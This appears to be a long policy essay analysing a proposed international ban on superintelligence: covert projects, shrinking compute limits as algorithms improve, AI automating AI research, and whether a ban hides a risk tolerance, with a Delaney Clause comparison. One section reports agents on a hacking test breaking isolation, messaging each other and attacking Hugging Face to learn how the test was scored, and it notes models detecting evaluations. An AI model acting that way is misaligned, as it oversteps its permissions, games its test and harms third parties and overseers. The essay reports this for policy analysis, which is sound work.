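Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last as long as necessary but admit that this "may not be practical". They recognise that members who fear a covert project might end the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of something like this under Plan A at around 20%. That figure is broader than the Plan A team's 10% estimate for a project that reaches expert-level AI undetected, because it covers both covert projects that overtake the deal and those that come close enough to force the other parties to respond.

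Suppose a US president thinks a covert foreign project would have a 90% chance of causing catastrophe if it succeeded, and an American project a 30% chance. If the ban continues, the risk is 90% multiplied by the chance that the covert project succeeds. If the president abandons the ban and the American project wins the race, the risk is 30%. On safety grounds alone, the president should leave the ban once the chance of covert success exceeds one in three. A president who thought both projects were equally dangerous would never have a safety reason to leave.

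A country's confidence in its own engineers therefore makes the agreement more fragile. If safety research during the ban lowered the president's estimate of the catastrophe risk from an American project from 30% to 9%, a one-in-ten chance of covert success would justify leaving, even though 9% is close to the 10% risk that MIRI calls unacceptable.

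## Dangerous capability from permitted work

Even if every country joined the ban and nobody cheated or left, danger could still grow, because a ban has to leave some AI work lawful, and that work can become more dangerous over time. Developers could learn to train more capable models within the limit on training runs. Users could find ways to get more capability from models that existed before the ban. AI systems could take over AI research. Somebody could also find a method that needs far less computation than deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which all the leading models use. The MIRI draft forbids much of the research that would lead to these results, but a ban that limited only the size of training runs would allow all of it.

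### How long a fixed limit lasts

The MIRI draft's upper limit for a training run is 10^24 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025, at 5 × 10^26, was 500 times as large. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a run of fixed size does the work of one g^t times larger after t years. A lawful run therefore matches the 2025 run once g^t reaches 500:

t = ln(500) / ln(g)

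The largest run that needs no approval, at 10^22 FLOP, has to make up a 50,000-fold shortfall. The table uses four published estimates of g.

| Efficiency gain per year | 10^24 FLOP matches the 2025 run after | 10^22 FLOP matches it after |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 16× | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

Matching a 2025 model would not be a catastrophe in itself, since such models already exist. But efficiency would keep improving. By the times in the right-hand column, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to one of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the 2025 record, and nobody knows what a model on that scale could do.

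The coalition could respond by lowering the limit. Its technical staff would test models trained between the two thresholds, partly to see how far algorithms had improved, and its director could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days in an emergency. But to hold capability steady, the coalition would have to cut the upper limit by a factor of g every year. The limit would reach 10^22 after about four years if g were 3, and after little more than one year if g were 60. Scher and colleagues accept that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

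### Where the rates come from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest rate. It uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so it might be 3.7 to 10.5 years before a lawful training run could match the 2025 one. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text.

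The 6× rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which merges the results of many tests into a single capability score, C. It assumes that

C = k ln(F) + b

where F is the computation used in training, k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since each generation shares one training recipe. They got an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The result depends heavily on k. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a central estimate of 4× a year and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×.

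The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least computation anyone had used to reach each of a dozen levels on Artificial Analysis's index of model performance between 2023 and 2025. The median rate at which the computation needed fell is 16× a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each level is about 60×. The rates for individual levels range from 2× to an implausible 30,000×, because each trend line rests on eight models at most. The author expects a rate of 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

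*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* makes the fast rates easier to believe by comparing two Qwen models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training computation, which works out to a gain in training efficiency of roughly 40× a year.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's analysis measures how quickly developers catch up with a level of capability that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The 6× estimate leaves out models known to be distilled. MIRI's figures also include gains from post-training, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as reasoning step by step. Models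 that reason at length need more computation each time someone uses them, and measures of training computation don't include this. Developers have also become better at preparing models for the tests themselves, so some of the measured progress may not be real.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and guesses that the true rate is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. At 10×, a lawful run would match the 2025 run in 2.7 years. The article, written by a contributor to the 2024 study, concedes that the study's statistical assumptions could have made its growth rate wrong by a large factor.

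The catch-up rates are probably more relevant to the first 500-fold gain, because the models a lawful developer would be trying to equal already exist and could be used to train its own. Beyond that point there would be no stronger model to learn from, so progress should slow towards the rate at the frontier. A lawful developer might therefore reach the 2025 level within two or three years and then take much longer to get well past it.

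### Why progress might slow under a ban

All of these rates come from a period when the industry was rapidly increasing the size of its training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that this growth caused much of the progress. Its experiments compare the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. At the scale of 2023 models, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale.

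If that is right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few old ideas that became more effective as training runs grew. A cap on the size of training runs would stop those gains from growing. Epoch AI calculates from the paper's results that efficiency improved by only 2.23× a year at 10^23 FLOP, a rate at which the first 500-fold gain would take 7.7 years. It cautions that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

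Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add material written by other models. A ban would cut the billions of dollars that AI companies spend on data, but unless the rules also covered data, a small team could still use an existing model to write better data for a lawful training run.

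### Research on a small budget

MIRI's drafters restrict research partly because progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size on the first day of a ban would shorten the 5.7 years in the table to 3.9, and inspectors might have no warning.

Controls on chips would not prevent most such research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), a MIRI colleague of Scher's, examined the innovations behind two leading models. About two-thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. A similar share used less than 10^22 FLOP in total. About half needed less than 8 H100s. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably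 find every cluster that small.

Counting innovations can mislead, because a few matter far more than the rest. A survey described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate. Practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones. A team with 16 chips could produce plenty of candidates without knowing which would work at scale.

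That is less reassuring under a ban than it would be today. To improve the best lawful model, an idea would only have to work at 10^24 FLOP, and an unmonitored team could test it at 10^22, a hundred times less. Lawful developers couldn't benefit from ideas that pay off only in enormous runs, but they could still use the rest.

### The whitelist and other checks

The draft's main answer is a whitelist of approved training methods, which would initially cover all the major known ones. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would approve the run in writing only if every technique was on the list. Software could do much of the checking, which would help protect trade secrets. An unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

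The whitelist would keep a new algorithm off the large monitored clusters, even if inspectors never learned who had invented it. It would not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP or to hidden chips. It would work better for algorithms than for data. The draft counts data curation as a training method, but Scher warns that inspectors might struggle to recognise an improvement in data, or even to define one. This gap is serious if Epoch AI is right that most progress comes from data.

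Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. For known organisations, he prefers automated review of their code and of what people ask their AI systems to do. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained gains in ability, though models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy verification would be overall.

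The law itself might deter more research than the inspectors would. Most researchers want to work legally, and investors would have little reason to fund a crime. Scher guesses that the total effort going into frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The MIRI author guessed at a smaller effect, with progress slowing to about a third of its present pace without the top 500 researchers.

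If progress slows to a third of its old pace, every time in the table triples. The first 500-fold gain would take 17 years instead of 5.7 at the slowest rate, and 4.6 instead of 1.5 at the fastest. At a tenth of the old pace, it would take 57 years at the slowest rate and 15 at the fastest. But cutting effort by 90% might not cut progress by 90%. If 500 people out of several thousand account for two-thirds of progress, the size of the slowdown depends on which researchers stop, and those who keep working illegally may be unusually able or committed.

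Officials would also have to decide which research to forbid. The draft permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robotics, as long as the work doesn't advance general ability. Officials often can't know beforehand whether it will. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, which a regulator could easily have classed as a harmless application. Scher sees the same difficulty in requiring researchers to register their plans, because nobody can reliably predict where research will lead.

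### Getting more from existing models

Developers can improve an old model without training a new one, so the draft sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and the draft treats preventing that as infeasible.

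A limit of 10^23 FLOP leaves room for substantial gains. In its review of the evidence, Epoch AI cites estimates that a single post-training technique is usually worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation. It puts the gain from the first reasoning models at about 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests. If a new technique gave a 10-fold gain to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the improved model would resemble one trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, though applying the technique might have taken only a tiny fraction of that computation. Techniques in use before the ban have presumably delivered most of their benefit, so the concern is new techniques.

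Some improvements need no training. Users can write better instructions, give a model more time to think, connect it to other software or set many copies to work on one problem. The draft's commentary counts better methods of running models as algorithmic progress and would restrict research into them. But its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as prompting. A company that found a much better way to organise a thousand copies of an old model could reasonably claim it was building a product.

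### AI systems that do AI research

The draft assumes that people still do most AI research. It says that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research themselves, which made it acceptable to leave them running. It adds that once AI could automate a substantial part of its own development, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would take more invasive measures.

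The 2026 figures weaken that assumption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the intern's successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

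Evidence from outside the companies is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original projects' researchers rejected both sets of results. Two cases can't establish much, but they fit the companies' accounts, in which AI does much of the labour while people still supply much of the judgment.

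If a ban were adopted now, lawful models could already do part of the work it forbids. A rule against developing AI that does AI research, such as the one in ControlAI's draft bill, would also need a way to stop people from misusing existing models. Inspectors could scan users' requests, but users can disguise them, and the scanning would cover only monitored chips. Inspectors could instead allow chips to run only approved models. Scher compares this restriction to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music, which have a poor record.

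Automation would also make watching a small number of experts less useful, since a secret project would need only chips and a copy of the right model. Scher sees one advantage for inspectors, because intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of researchers.

The worst case is a loop in which AI improves the software, the better software makes the AI more productive, and each round is faster than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that hardware limits would then stop mattering, and that safeguards adequate at the start could quickly become insufficient. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on what economists call the returns to research. The loop speeds up if doubling all the research ever done more than doubles the software's efficiency, and dies away if efficiency less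 than doubles.

Published estimates of these returns fall on both sides of that line. Epoch AI argues that they are too low in one respect, because they assume efficiency grows only 3× a year, and too high in another, because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Its writer thinks a self-sustaining explosion probably won't happen, but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year once AI research is automated. Epoch AI's index of frontier capability rose at a fairly steady pace from late 2024 to September 2026, so the automation that companies report had not yet produced an obvious acceleration.

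A ban should make the loop harder to sustain because it would cap the large runs that researchers use to confirm and exploit their ideas. This argument is good for gains that depend on scale, but much weaker for gains from better data, which existing models can already help write.

### Methods other than deep learning

A limit measured in FLOP works only as long as powerful AI needs a lot of computation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches would probably need far less, and that their agreement would fail if one succeeded. They mention AI modelled on the brain, evolutionary algorithms and the older approach of programming explicit rules. Their draft defines AI broadly because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by a method the text didn't mention.

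People learn from much less data than current models do, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that much more data-efficient algorithms remain to be found. This comparison does not show how soon anyone will find one. In online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware if they can keep sharing their results freely. Another participant considers this unlikely, because around 90% of past algorithmic progress depended on scale.

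Past progress within deep learning is weak evidence about a method outside it. For a ban of five years, the chance of a wholly new approach may be small enough to rely on the research restrictions alone. Over 30 or 50 years, it should count as a substantial share of the residual risk. Inspectors could do least about this share, because they would be looking for large clusters of chips and a successful project might not have any.

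### Catastrophe from AI below superintelligence

Even if a ban prevented superintelligence forever, weaker AI could still cause disasters. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

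The attack shows that present systems can carry out a large, coordinated intrusion that nobody ordered, though it was not a catastrophe and the agents were not superintelligent. A limit on training would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were using abilities they already had. An earlier ban might have stopped OpenAI from building the models, but a ban adopted today would come too late to do so.

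Biological weapons could do far more harm. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 safety assessment of two new models, states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model did not reach its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The company was assessing its own product, and a test of what a model knows is only indirect evidence of what a terrorist could make with it. But a ban on superintelligence would not remove Mythos 5 from use, so preventing misuse would still depend on the safeguards working every time.

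Misusing a finished model takes little computation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an old one dangerously. Companies already look for users trying to make biological weapons, but the drafters don't know how thorough those checks are.

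Better algorithms make this problem worse well before they make superintelligence possible. By the table's figures, anyone with 16 H100s could train a model equal to the 2025 frontier within about three to ten years, without approval or the safeguards that companies add. Effective research restrictions would also delay this, so the MIRI draft would have this benefit however near or far off superintelligence is.

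The British and American bills go further in regulating weaker systems, but neither would recall models whose weights are already public.

How much dangerous capability from permitted work adds to the remaining risk depends on which catastrophes a government counts. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban leaves a 3% risk of catastrophe from superintelligence over 30 years, and that weaker AI independently adds 0.1% a year, or about 3% over the same period. A government that counts both faces a total risk of about 6%. Enforcement strict enough to halve the risk from superintelligence would lower that total only to about 4.5%.

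A ban could reduce the second risk by freezing AI at its present level and giving people time to secure their computers and prepare for epidemics. Scher and colleagues expect some benefit of this kind, but they think attackers will keep an advantage in some fields, possibly including biology. Governments could reduce the risk further by switching off the most capable existing models or inspecting everything people do with them. Switching off the models would give up the benefits that make the MIRI draft easier to accept, and inspecting their use would extend surveillance from a few thousand researchers to everyone who uses AI.

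## Whether a ban contains an unstated risk tolerance

Governments could lower each part of the remaining risk by making a ban stricter, but at some point they would stop. This is the starting point for an argument that even an outright prohibition depends on a judgment about how much risk to accept:

1. Advocates offer a ban as a way to avoid choosing an acceptable probability of catastrophe.
2. No feasible ban removes all the risk.
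3. The people who design a ban must choose how strict, how intrusive and how long it will be.
4. Anyone who stops at a given level of strictness accepts the risk left at that level.
5. So a ban contains a risk tolerance, meaning a probability of harm that its designers are prepared to accept, even if they never state it.

If the argument is right, a ban is more like a safety standard than it seems. Both would depend on someone's view of how much risk is too much, but only the standard would require anyone to defend that view in public.

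### What advocates claim

The first premise is mostly wrong about the people who have written the drafts, because they were not trying to avoid probabilities. Scher and colleagues, for example, advise world leaders to weigh the likelihood and consequences of the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

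Their statement that a superintelligence breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once" expresses an aim, though it does suggest a promise of complete safety. A hospital can likewise aim never to give a patient the wrong blood without claiming that its checks always work. They also write that their agreement would hold until AI development can proceed "without these risks", which again suggests complete safety. The 2025 Statement doesn't mention probability.

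A weaker version of the premise is true, because none of the published texts gives an acceptable probability of catastrophe. That is enough for the rest of the argument, which is about what a ban involves, not how people advertise it. But without the stronger version, critics can't fairly accuse MIRI of avoiding the question.

### Whether some risk must remain

MIRI concedes the second premise for a ban that some countries have not joined. MIRI writes that without global coverage, a pause "cannot fully eliminate the risk" of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. Even if every country joined, risks would remain from covert projects, countries withdrawing and work the ban permits.

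The designers of a ban have to judge the remaining risk on the evidence they have. One objection is that even a weak ban might leave no risk from superintelligence, because superintelligence is impossible or depends on a discovery that nobody will make for two centuries. That may be true, but the designers can't know it, and anyone certain that superintelligence was impossible would have no reason to ban it.

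Another objection is that governments could remove the risk with an extreme ban, by destroying every computer and stopping anyone from building another. The premise covers only "feasible" bans, which excludes this one, but there is no sharp line between what governments cannot do and what they are unwilling to do.

### Who makes the choices

The MIRI draft supports the third premise because it explains many of its choices. It describes its numerical thresholds as best guesses that need further study. It sets the largest unmonitored cluster at 16 H100-equivalents, which is meant to be high enough that ordinary people would not break the rules and low enough that cheats would struggle to spread a forbidden training run over many small clusters. It keeps existing chips in use, even though this shortens the breakout time, in an attempt to "balance costs and benefits", and it admits that the balance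 may not be the best one.

A defender of the ban could reply that political constraints determine these choices. If governments would sign only one version, a negotiator who accepts it has expressed no view about acceptable risk. That is a fair defence of the negotiator, but not of the governments, because they create the constraints. If a cabinet refuses to let inspectors into its military computing centres, its refusal makes a stricter ban infeasible. The most reluctant government whose signature the ban needs therefore still makes the choice.

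### Accepting a risk and failing to prevent it

The fourth premise is the weakest. Every city outlaws murder but employs a limited number of police, so some murders happen. The city permits none of them and prosecutes all those it can, so it would be odd to say that it accepts a certain number of murders a year in the way it accepts factory noise up to a legal limit. Similarly, a coalition enforcing a ban has not permitted a covert project that it fails to detect.

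But the city does accept some risk by spending money on schools instead of hiring more police. A decision-maker accepts part of a risk if they reject an available measure that would remove that part because of the measure's cost. If no available measure would remove it, or if they adopt one that doesn't work, they have only failed to prevent it.

Suppose a ban leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe over 30 years. Inspecting every military data centre would cut this to 4%, and dismantling the existing chips as well would cut it to 2%. Nobody knows how to remove the last 2%. If governments refuse the inspections to protect military secrets and keep the chips because existing AI is useful, they accept the three percentage points of risk they could have removed, not all five.

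A government can accept the risk that remains under a ban without knowing how large it is, just as someone who drives after drinking accepts extra danger without knowing how much. But it is harder to argue that a government chose a particular level of risk if it didn't know the figures.

Even with perfect information, a government that turns down a safer option does not reveal what level of risk it considers tolerable. The governments in the example might have dismantled the chips if doing so had removed ten percentage points of risk. They might also adopt a safeguard that required little sacrifice when the risk was already down to 0.1%. Their choices show how much they would give up for a given reduction in risk, and two countries that agreed about this could end up with very different residual risks if one had less burdensome safeguards available. The fourth premise therefore does not establish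 that anyone has a risk tolerance in the conclusion's sense of a ceiling on the probability of harm.

Some refusals have little to do with cost. For example, Scher and colleagues object to monitoring home computers on moral grounds. Their objection implies a risk threshold only if some level of danger would change their minds. If they would refuse when the danger was 1% but agree when it was 90%, their threshold is somewhere in between.

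### An absolute ban in American food law

American food law provides a test, now more than sixty years long, of whether officials can enforce an absolute ban without setting an acceptable level of risk. In the 1950s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed food to contain small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. Representative James Delaney wanted that door "slammed shut and locked". In 1958 Congress adopted the Delaney Clause, under which no food additive can be considered safe if it is found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists had testified that nobody could determine a safe level for such substances.

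Congress added a similar clause for colour additives in 1960. Arthur Flemming, whose department included the FDA, told legislators that its scientists had full discretion to decide whether a substance caused cancer in test animals, but no reliable basis for setting a safe dose once they decided that it did. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reason the same way when they argue that nobody can yet say what would make one safe.

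Difficulties arose with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone drug that farmers gave to livestock. DES causes cancer but leaves an animal's body quickly. In 1962 Congress made an exception, known as the DES proviso, for cancer-causing feed additives that did not harm the animal and left "no residue" in its meat, milk or eggs. Government-approved tests would determine whether any residue remained.

The Kennedy administration assured Congress that there would still be no tolerance for carcinogens in food. Representative Leonor Sullivan disagreed, because new tests kept finding residues that older ones had missed. The government had already spent $10 million taking hormone-treated chickens off the market for that reason. She tried to delete the proviso but lost.

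Every test misses residues below some size, and Congress had not said how sensitive a test must be, so the FDA had to decide. According to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, the agency turned to estimates of risk. It proposed that a test should be able to detect any residue that would, on very cautious assumptions, give a person a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. Smaller residues could go undetected.

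In 1987 the FDA went further and defined "no residue" as a concentration below the one-in-a-million level, so a residue that inspectors had found could legally count as none. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected this definition in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), concluding that a detected residue cannot be "no residue", however small the risk. But it let the FDA consider risk when judging whether a test was good enough, and did not require the agency to adopt the most sensitive test available.

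The FDA followed this advice in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002), which deleted the definition but kept the one-in-a-million level as the benchmark for approving tests. Since then the law has allowed no detectable residue, and the one-in-a-million level has determined only how sensitive the tests must be. Similarly, a ban on superintelligence would forbid every such system, but somebody would still have to decide how small a hidden project inspectors should be able to find.

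### The courts and the one-in-a-million exception

The FDA also tried to write a risk threshold into the prohibition. In 1986 it approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel put the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. The agency relied on the *de minimis* doctrine, under which the law ignores trivial matters, and proposed to exempt any risk below one in a million.

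In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), Judge Williams agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". For comparison, eating one peanut with the permitted amount of a natural toxin every 250 days would carry a one-in-a-million risk. But Congress had considered and rejected letting officials approve minute amounts of carcinogens. If the rule had bad results, the FDA would have to ask Congress to change it.

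Williams suggested that legislators might have wanted an absolute rule because they were alarmed about cancer, thought dyes had little value, and could correct any mistake later. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence are at least as alarmed, and they too would let governments lift it later. But they can't say that superintelligence has little value, because MIRI hopes it will eventually benefit humanity. An absolute rule would therefore give up more here than it did with dyes, so its defenders have more to justify.

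As Williams pointed out, the rule could also make people less safe. A company that could not use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of poisoning people in some other way. An AI ban could have a similar effect if limits on large training runs pushed researchers towards methods that needed fewer chips and were harder to detect.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried much the same thing as the FDA and also lost. According to GAO, Congress's auditing office, the EPA generally treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or less as negligible. On that basis, it let four cancer-causing pesticides remain in processed foods. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), Judge Schroeder overruled the agency because Congress had meant to prohibit carcinogenic additives "regardless of the degree of risk involved".

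The Supreme Court let that decision stand in 1993. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* that, according to EPA officials, at least 32 pesticides might face bans. *Legislative History of the Pesticide Residues Amendment of 1954* explains that regulators could still weigh benefits against risks when they set limits for pesticides on raw crops. A farmer might therefore be allowed to use a pesticide on tomatoes sold fresh but not on tomatoes sold for canning.

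Congress resolved this in 1996 by taking pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause. It gave raw and processed food a single standard, "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". Turner (2011) reads the new standard as allowing at most a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. But as the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* notes, Congress did not repeal the clause, and the zero-risk standard still applied to other food additives.

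Officials still enforce the rule against additives they consider harmless. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and oral medicines because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The FDA (2025) said it was acting "as a matter of law". The dye affects rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and the agency said the evidence did not support claims that it endangers people. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to change their recipes.

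The dye cases are good evidence against the claim that every prohibition contains an unstated acceptable probability. Congress wrote a rule without one, and two courts stopped agencies from adding one. But officials still have some discretion over whether the rule applies. The FDA once approved the dye Green No. 5, which contained a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. Another court upheld the decision. Officials enforcing the MIRI draft would have similar discretion in deciding which research "materially" advances towards superintelligence.

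### Where the analogy fails

The Delaney Clause governed identifiable products that companies had to submit to one national regulator for approval. If nobody could test for a drug's residues well enough, the FDA could take the safer course and refuse to approve it. Nobody running a covert AI project applies for approval, so if inspectors have no good way of finding the project, it continues, which is the more dangerous result.

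The FDA could also estimate cancer risks from animal experiments, in which scientists gave rats different doses and counted the tumours, although these estimates involved many assumptions. No comparable experiment could show how the chance of catastrophe changes with the number of hidden chips. The history of the DES proviso therefore shows why inspectors need a standard, but gives little reason to think that a coalition could calculate one as the FDA did.

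Mistakes were easier to correct, too. If the FDA approved a harmful dye, some users might develop cancer, but the agency could withdraw the dye and protect everyone else. Ban advocates fear that the first mistake with superintelligence would leave no chance to correct it.

### The case for the ban

The people who design and run a ban judge risk at four main points, and not all of these judgments require a probability. The first point is the decision to have a ban. Scher and colleagues make an explicit judgment about probability when they write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". This implies that their tolerance is below 10%, but not how far below.

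Taken literally, the 10% limit applies to the ban as well, so a ban that left a 12% chance of extinction would also be unacceptable. Advocates could answer that 12% is still lower than the risk without a ban, but they would then be comparing two options, and the 10% limit would no longer matter.

Scher and colleagues compare the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence with far smaller risks that societies strictly control. This comparison does not set a maximum acceptable risk for a ban either, because people still take many of those smaller risks. For example, nuclear power stations have elaborate safety systems, and governments let them operate.

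Advocates who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can support a ban without a precise risk tolerance, because they need only believe that near-certain extinction is worse than a ban's drawbacks. The 10% figure is for readers who are less sure.

### Thresholds and inspections

Designers can choose among training limits by ranking them, without stating a probability. A group might prefer a limit of 10^24 FLOP to one of 10^25 because the lower limit seems much safer and has few added drawbacks, but everyone in the group still needs some idea of how much safer the lower limit would be. Feasibility explains part of the MIRI draft, such as the decision not to inspect small clusters, but not the limit of 10^24, since inspectors could enforce a lower limit on the large clusters they would already be monitoring.

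Inspections are harder to design without a stated acceptable probability of catastrophe. Someone has to decide how many sites to visit and how likely the visits should be to expose a hidden project, as arms-control inspectors have had to do. If the coalition instead inspected as much as its budget allowed, whoever set the budget would be deciding how much risk to leave.

### The test for lifting the ban

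Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting restrictions, none of which is numerical. They include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project that proceeds cautiously.

Experts can agree that a superintelligence is safe but disagree about how small the risk must be for it to count as safe. Suppose every expert calls a proposed system safe, but half of them mean that the chance of losing control is below 1% and the other half mean that it is below one in a million. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. Since no one can prove that the chance is zero, a government that lifts the ban must accept some probability of disaster, whether or not it asks the experts for a figure.

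A government could instead lift the ban once building superintelligence under supervision became less dangerous than keeping the ban. This test compares two probabilities, so it needs no ceiling on acceptable risk. But if a failing ban carried a 20% risk and a supervised project 15%, the government would lift the ban, even though MIRI considers 10% unacceptable.

Only a permanent ban avoids the problem altogether. Flemming took a middle course with carcinogens by promising to ask Congress for permission to set safe doses if scientists ever found a sound way to do so. He thought elected representatives should make that decision. The 2025 Statement's demand for public support would similarly give non-experts a say in how much risk to take.

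### The response to suspected cheating

Under MIRI's proposal, anyone "credibly moving towards ASI" would face first sanctions, then cyberattacks, and then the seizure or disabling of their hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy the hardware. The draft presumes that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. Leaders would still have to judge whether the forbidden work was taking place.

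That judgment requires an estimate of how likely it is that a suspected site contains a real project. Suppose that bombing the site would certainly end any project there but would have a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war, and that a real project left alone would have a 40% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe. Bombing reduces the overall danger only if the chance that the site contains a project exceeds 2% divided by 40%, or 5%. In the earlier example of inspectors checking 1,000 sites for one covert project, a single alarm had about a 4% chance of being real, which is below that threshold. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also sounded an alarm, the chance would rise to about 67%.

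In this calculation leaders choose the less dangerous option without having to say how much danger is acceptable. They could also decide in advance to attack whenever two tests agreed, much as the Delaney Clause automatically bans a substance once scientists find that it causes cancer. That would spare them from estimating probabilities in a crisis, but whoever wrote the rule would first have to consider how often both tests could be wrong at once. MIRI's gradual escalation makes the problem easier, because governments can impose sanctions on weaker evidence than they would want before an air strike.

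### The version that survives

A ban does not necessarily contain an unstated risk tolerance. A legislature can forbid superintelligence without choosing an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and the ban's designers can make it as strict as they can without approving of the remaining risk. No one can infer the maximum risk they would accept from the safeguards they rejected.

The designers of a ban accept extra risk when they reject an available safety measure because it is too expensive or would sacrifice too much privacy, political support or useful AI. MIRI's decision to keep existing chips is the clearest example. The people who run the ban will also need to judge probabilities when they design inspections and respond to suspected cheating. Any government that later lifts the ban will have to accept some chance of disaster.

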